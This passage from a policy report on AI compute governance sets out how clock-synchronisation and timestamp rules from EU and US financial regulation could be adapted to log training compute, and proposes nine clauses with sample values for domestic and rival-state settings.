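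Cankaya's taps send only hashes, without timestamps, because the prover fears that the verifier's tap will leak its secrets and the verifier fears that the prover will smuggle out the results of hidden work. Cankaya and colleagues also want rules to limit how much unverifiable information, such as precise timestamps and temperature readings, the data centre's ordinary traffic may contain.

A device can also encode a message in the timing of its packets, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. With a holding period of 10 milliseconds, a prover could still signal up to 19 bits per period by varying the number of packets, and potentially far more by changing their order, so the design holds both fixed. The hashes go through a similar delay before they reach the verifier. This makes their arrival times less exact by a few milliseconds, which doesn't matter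 for a ledger measured in hours.

An accurate arrival time can help the verifier guess what a hash conceals. If a hash covers a message with a single token, the verifier can try each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens until one matches. Including a creation time in the message makes guessing harder, but if that time is in whole seconds, a verifier that knows when the hash arrived has only a few values to try. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together. With 100 packets in each hash, guessing becomes impractical, but each arrival time then covers a longer stretch of work.

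## What should a rule on compute timestamps specify?

A rule on compute timestamps should list the events that need a timestamp, limit how far the clock may differ from UTC, specify what happens when part of the record is missing, and require the operator to promptly file its records with a third party. AI law has no such rule yet, but financial law has had detailed clock rules for years. Their documentation and auditing requirements would suit AI compute well, though their microsecond limits mostly would not.

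### Clock rules in European finance

A stock exchange can receive thousands of orders a second. A regulator investigating market manipulation may have to put the orders from several exchanges in sequence, which works only if their clocks agree. The EU published a clock standard for this purpose in 2017. ESMA's *RTS 25* (2015), the draft by the EU's securities regulator, already contained the limits of the final version:

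| Activity | Largest permitted offset from UTC |
|---|---|
| High-frequency trading; exchanges that process an order within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds |
| Slower exchanges; most other trading | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice, negotiated deals, and quotes that need a human reply | 1 second |

The last group has a looser limit because people take time to agree on such trades and enter them in the system, so a more accurate clock wouldn't make the recorded time more meaningful.

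The standard also requires traceability to UTC. Exchanges and trading firms must document how their systems obtain the time, identify exactly where the software applies a timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. They must review the arrangement at least once a year. They may use satellite time if they correct for any offset from UTC. GPS time, for example, is 18 seconds ahead.

Delegated Regulation 2025/1155 replaced the 2017 standard on 2 March 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ five Level 2 measures relating to the consolidated tape* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), adopted that June, keeps the three limits but covers more organisations. Services that publish trades, or combine them into a single feed, must now keep their clocks accurate to within 1 millisecond. An exchange whose clocks miss the required accuracy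 can now temporarily lose its share of the revenue from the combined feed for shares.

AFME (2024), a trade association for banks and other financial firms, asked for a one-second limit for publishing many trades outside the share market, but the Commission kept the publishers' limit at 1 millisecond.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) also requires the fastest systems to record time in steps of 0.1 microseconds, while the earlier standard allowed 1 microsecond. Its table for trading firms omits the 2015 draft's row for "any other trading activity", which had a limit of 1 millisecond. A rule that sets limits by activity needs such a default, or it may leave some activities without a limit.

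### The American audit trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a central record of orders and trades in US shares and options. According to the CAT NMS Plan's *Standards for Self Reporting Deviations of Clock Synchronization Standards to FINRA CAT* (2020), exchanges must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of the time kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Brokers must keep theirs within 50 milliseconds, and both are allowed one second for manual orders.

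An exchange and a broker can both comply and still record timestamps 50.1 milliseconds apart for the same event. WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported industry doubts that such records would be accurate enough to compare.

FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017), a rule from the body that oversees US brokers, counts both the delay in receiving the time and the drift since the last correction towards the 50-millisecond limit. Brokers must synchronise their clocks before the market opens each day and check them again during the day. One correction a day would rarely be enough, because a clock that drifts at 15 ppm uses up 50 milliseconds in 56 minutes, by the interval formula given earlier. Brokers must also log each synchronisation and its result, keep five years of logs, and periodically certify that they comply. The CAT NMS Plan's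 *What clock synchronization procedures are required* adds that brokers should set the times of the daily checks in advance.

Brokers must report a clock only if it is wrong by twice the limit or breaches the limit ten times within 24 hours, and they have until 8 a.m. on the third trading day afterwards. On the form, they state how often they synchronise and monitor the clock, because that indicates how long the fault may have lasted. Under FINRA's *6865. Time Stamp and Clock Synchronization Rule Violations* (2017), a firm may be in violation if it shows a "pattern or practice" of using unsynchronised clocks without reasonable justification. The CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization Assessment* (2017) describes a yearly assessment of whether the limits need to change.

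### Fines for bad timestamps

FindKnowDo's *NYSE Texas Fines Firm for CAT Trade Reporting Failures* describes a firm that sent the audit trail about 14.8 billion events with wrong timestamps. A coding error put a zero in the tenths-of-a-second field, which could make an event appear up to about 0.9 seconds too early. The firm also left out about 16.2 billion cancellations. It agreed to a censure and a $200,000 fine for both failures and for poor supervision. NYSE Texas' *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent* (2025), a settlement with Alpha Trading, lists the same rules and fine, so it is very probably the same case.

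For a long time the firm didn't check the accuracy of its accepted records. It then began to compare three records a quarter by hand, a sample the exchange called "unreasonably small". Three random checks have only a 3% chance of finding a fault that affects 1% of records.

Wells Fargo's brokerage arm paid $75,000 over order times that its staff had entered incorrectly by hand (FX News Group, *FINRA fines Wells Fargo for inaccurate order receipt time reports*). The broker Instinet paid $3.8 million to settle a case over late and inaccurate reports of many kinds. *Instinet fined $3.8M by FINRA over deficient CAT reports* (Brasseur, 2023) puts the number of reports in the tens of billions. Katten's *FINRA Settles First Significant CAT Reporting Enforcement Action* mentions wrong event timestamps among about 180 types of error, so the fine is weak evidence of how seriously the regulator took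 the timestamps alone.

The coding error and the manual entries would have made the records wrong even if the clocks had been perfectly accurate. An AI regulator should therefore require software to create the timestamps, and auditors should test finished records as well as clocks.

### Qualified electronic timestamps

Financial firms mostly date their own records, but the EU also regulates companies that timestamp records for others. Under the eIDAS Regulation (910/2014), a "qualified" timestamp must come from a provider that a national supervisor has approved and that an accredited body audits at least every two years. A court must presume that the timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data has not changed since, so anyone who disputes the date has to prove it wrong. A court can't reject a timestamp just because it isn't qualified, but the party relying on it may have to prove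 that it is accurate.

The Regulation requires only an accurate time source linked to UTC. The European standard for timestamp providers, ETSI EN 319 421, limits clock error to one second, and a provider whose clock is off by more than its declared accuracy allows must stop issuing timestamps until it has fixed the fault.

One-second accuracy is more than enough for a compute record. The presumption would help an honest developer as well as a regulator. If they disagreed about when the developer produced a compute estimate, a qualified timestamp would establish that the document existed by a certain day. The presumption doesn't cover the figures in the document. It also has no automatic force outside the EU, so rival states would have to write their own version into an agreement.

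### What carries over to AI compute

Traceability requirements can apply to data centres almost unchanged, but a rule should specify which event marks the start of a job. A job could "start" when the scheduling software reserves the chips, when the program loads, or when the first training step begins. If ten minutes pass between the reservation and the first training step, the difference on 10,000 chips is about 1,667 chip-hours. An operator that changed its definition halfway through a project would distort its own totals even if every clock were accurate.

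Financial rules set microsecond limits because thousands of trading orders can arrive within a second, and a training run has nothing comparable. Between rivals, fine timestamps can even be harmful, because a device can hide messages in digits that the other side can't check. European financial rules require timestamps of a given precision "or better", but a compute rule may need to forbid timestamps finer than one second.

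The larger difference is that fewer outside parties keep records of compute use than of trades. A trade has a buyer, a seller and usually an exchange, and each keeps its own log. If a broker falsified the time of an order, the exchange's log would contradict it. Financial regulators can let firms run their own clocks partly because these other records exist. For a developer that rents its chips, the only comparable outside record is the cloud provider's bills, which show when the developer used them. A developer that trains in its own data centre may have no outside record at all. A compute rule therefore has to create one, which is the purpose of the logging deadline in the seventh clause below.

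### Nine clauses and their reasons

1. The operator dates the start and end of every job, each checkpoint, each change in the number of chips, and the moment when the running total passes a legal threshold. Starts and ends give the chip-hours, and checkpoints give a verifier something to recompute. No clock can observe a threshold crossing, because it is the result of a calculation, so that entry must also state the utilisation assumed. A default should cover events that the rule doesn't name.

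2. Every timestamp stays within a maximum offset from UTC. As in the American rule, the limit includes network delay and drift. Without this, an operator could comply on paper by measuring its clocks only just after correcting them.

3. The operator declares a drift bound and keeps the measurements that support it. Nobody can otherwise calculate how wrong a clock may have been between two corrections, and an old or overheated crystal can exceed the rate its manufacturer gives.

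4. No clock runs longer than a set time without synchronisation. This limit follows from the previous two. Once the time is up, the device should keep logging but mark its entries as uncertain, since an uncertain entry is more useful than none.

5. The operator compares at least three time sources from different organisations, at least one of them outside its control. If two sources disagree, nothing shows which is wrong. Three servers that all take their time from GPS should count as one source, because a GPS fault would affect all three.

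6. The log records the time, size and cause of every clock correction, and the operator never rewrites earlier entries. If entries are missing, the regulator presumes that the chips worked at full speed unless the operator shows otherwise. On the example cluster of 10,000 chips, an accidental gap of one hour would add only 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the European threshold. A prover that left out 5.7 days to hide about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP would have 4.9 × 10^24 added to its total, so it would gain nothing by leaving the gap.

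7. An outside party receives a hash of the log by a fixed deadline. From then on, the operator can't change what it wrote without detection. A shorter deadline leaves less time to prepare a false version.

8. The operator keeps the records for a set period and renews their timestamps before the cryptography becomes weak. A total can matter years later, for example when another company modifies the model and has to compare its own compute with the original.

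9. Somebody who doesn't depend on the operator audits the clocks and a random sample of records. The auditor needs access to the original logs, because the outside party holds only hashes. The rule should fix the sample size, or an operator may settle on three records a quarter.

### Sample values for two settings

The values below are illustrations worked out from the drift rates and sampling odds given earlier. No law or published proposal contains them. In the domestic case, a developer rents chips from a cloud provider in the regulator's own country. In the other case, two rival states monitor each other's data centres with sealed logging devices that have no network connection.

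| Clause | Domestic cloud | Rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Job starts and ends, changes in chip numbers, daily checkpoints, threshold crossings | The same, plus every restart and every opening of a seal |
| Maximum offset | 1 second | 1 minute |
| Drift bound | 100 ppm | 5 ppm |
| Longest time without synchronisation | 2 hours | 90 days |
| Time sources | Three, at least one outside the operator's control | One sealed clock per side, plus a third source that both accept when setting them |
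| Gaps and corrections | Report gaps over an hour, and corrections over a minute, within 3 working days | Report every gap or correction within 24 hours |
| Outside logging | A hash every 24 hours | Hashes to both sides within 10 minutes |
| Retention | 10 years after the model's release | Hashes for the life of the agreement, underlying data for 1 year |
| Audit | Independent firm, yearly, 300 records | The other side's inspectors, every 90 days, 3,000 records |

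The clock values are consistent with each other. At 100 ppm, a clock drifts by 0.72 seconds in two hours, which leaves 0.28 seconds of a one-second limit for synchronisation errors. At 5 ppm, it drifts by 39 seconds in 90 days, which is within a minute.

The rival states have the looser offset limit, although they trust each other less, because their devices stay offline. A network connection would let the devices synchronise more often, but it would give each side a way to interfere with the clock or smuggle out data. A minute's error at each end of a 30-day run changes the duration by less than 0.005%, so the states lose almost nothing by staying offline. They have more need of quick logging and frequent inspection.

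The second column has a larger sample because the stakes are higher. By the sampling formula given earlier, 300 checks would very probably catch a prover that falsifies 1% of its records, and 3,000 would be just as likely to catch one that falsifies only 0.1%.

The values would need testing before anyone put them into law. Under the gap limit, for example, a cluster that restarts hundreds of times could lose many hours in 50-minute gaps without having to report any of them, so a regulator might also limit the monthly total.

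### What the clauses would cost

Accurate clocks are cheap compared with the chips in a cluster. Ordinary servers already synchronise over the network, and two rubidium clocks at the top price quoted earlier would cost $10,000. The chips in the example cluster, at $30,000 each, cost $300 million.

Storage is also cheap if the operator keeps only the log. If each of 10,000 chips produces a 200-byte entry every minute, the log grows by about 1 terabyte a year. Storing one copy of that would cost less than €20 at the hard-drive prices in Cankaya and colleagues' estimate. Keeping every checkpoint and all the training data would cost far more, so the table gives a shorter period for the underlying data in an agreement between states.

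Most of the expense would be staff time for documentation, audits and fault reports, and unnecessarily strict limits would increase it. The American exchanges made this argument when they asked for a later deadline for brokers' clocks that don't record milliseconds, saying in a Federal Register notice (2017) that the delay would bring significant savings without harming the audit trail. Similarly, a 50-millisecond limit for AI clusters would produce many fault reports about errors that don't affect a compute total.

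In an agreement between rival states, the sealed devices, inspectors and protection of secrets would cost much more than the clocks inside.

### Do self-reported dates suffice?

A developer might object, with some justification, that none of this is necessary while companies cooperate. The European Commission already relies on providers' own compute estimates and allows an error of 30%. A cooperative developer can calculate its total compute without a clock, and a regulator with a small budget may learn more from checking the utilisation figure than the dates. Finance also relies heavily on self-reporting, since brokers maintain their own clocks, certify their own compliance and report their own faults.

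But a firm can misreport for a long time through a simple mistake, as the broker behind the 14.8 billion wrong timestamps did. Cooperation doesn't help if the company doesn't know its records are wrong. Regular comparison with an outside record could reveal such a mistake early, and developers have reason to want that because they are liable for late notifications.

Cooperation is also least certain when a date matters most. A developer may have reported honestly for years and then find that one run passed the threshold three weeks before it notified anyone. The developer then faces a possible fine, which gives it an incentive to move the date. Daily hash deposits prevent this, but only if the developer was already making them, because nobody can create the timestamps afterwards.

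This suggests that a domestic regulator should adopt the inexpensive clauses first: a clear definition of each event, ordinary synchronisation, a daily hash, and an audit that compares the log with the cloud provider's bills. Tamper-resistant clocks in every chip would be hard to justify while developers cooperate and compute estimates may be off by 30%. Developers that own their data centres are harder to audit because there is no independent bill to compare with the log. The regulator could ask them for more frequent hashes, or for power readings from the electricity supplier.

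The objection fails between rival states, because each side wants an agreement so that it doesn't have to take the other's word. Self-reports would still be useful as declarations to test. A state that has declared specific dates and chip-hours can't easily change its account when an inspector finds a discrepancy.
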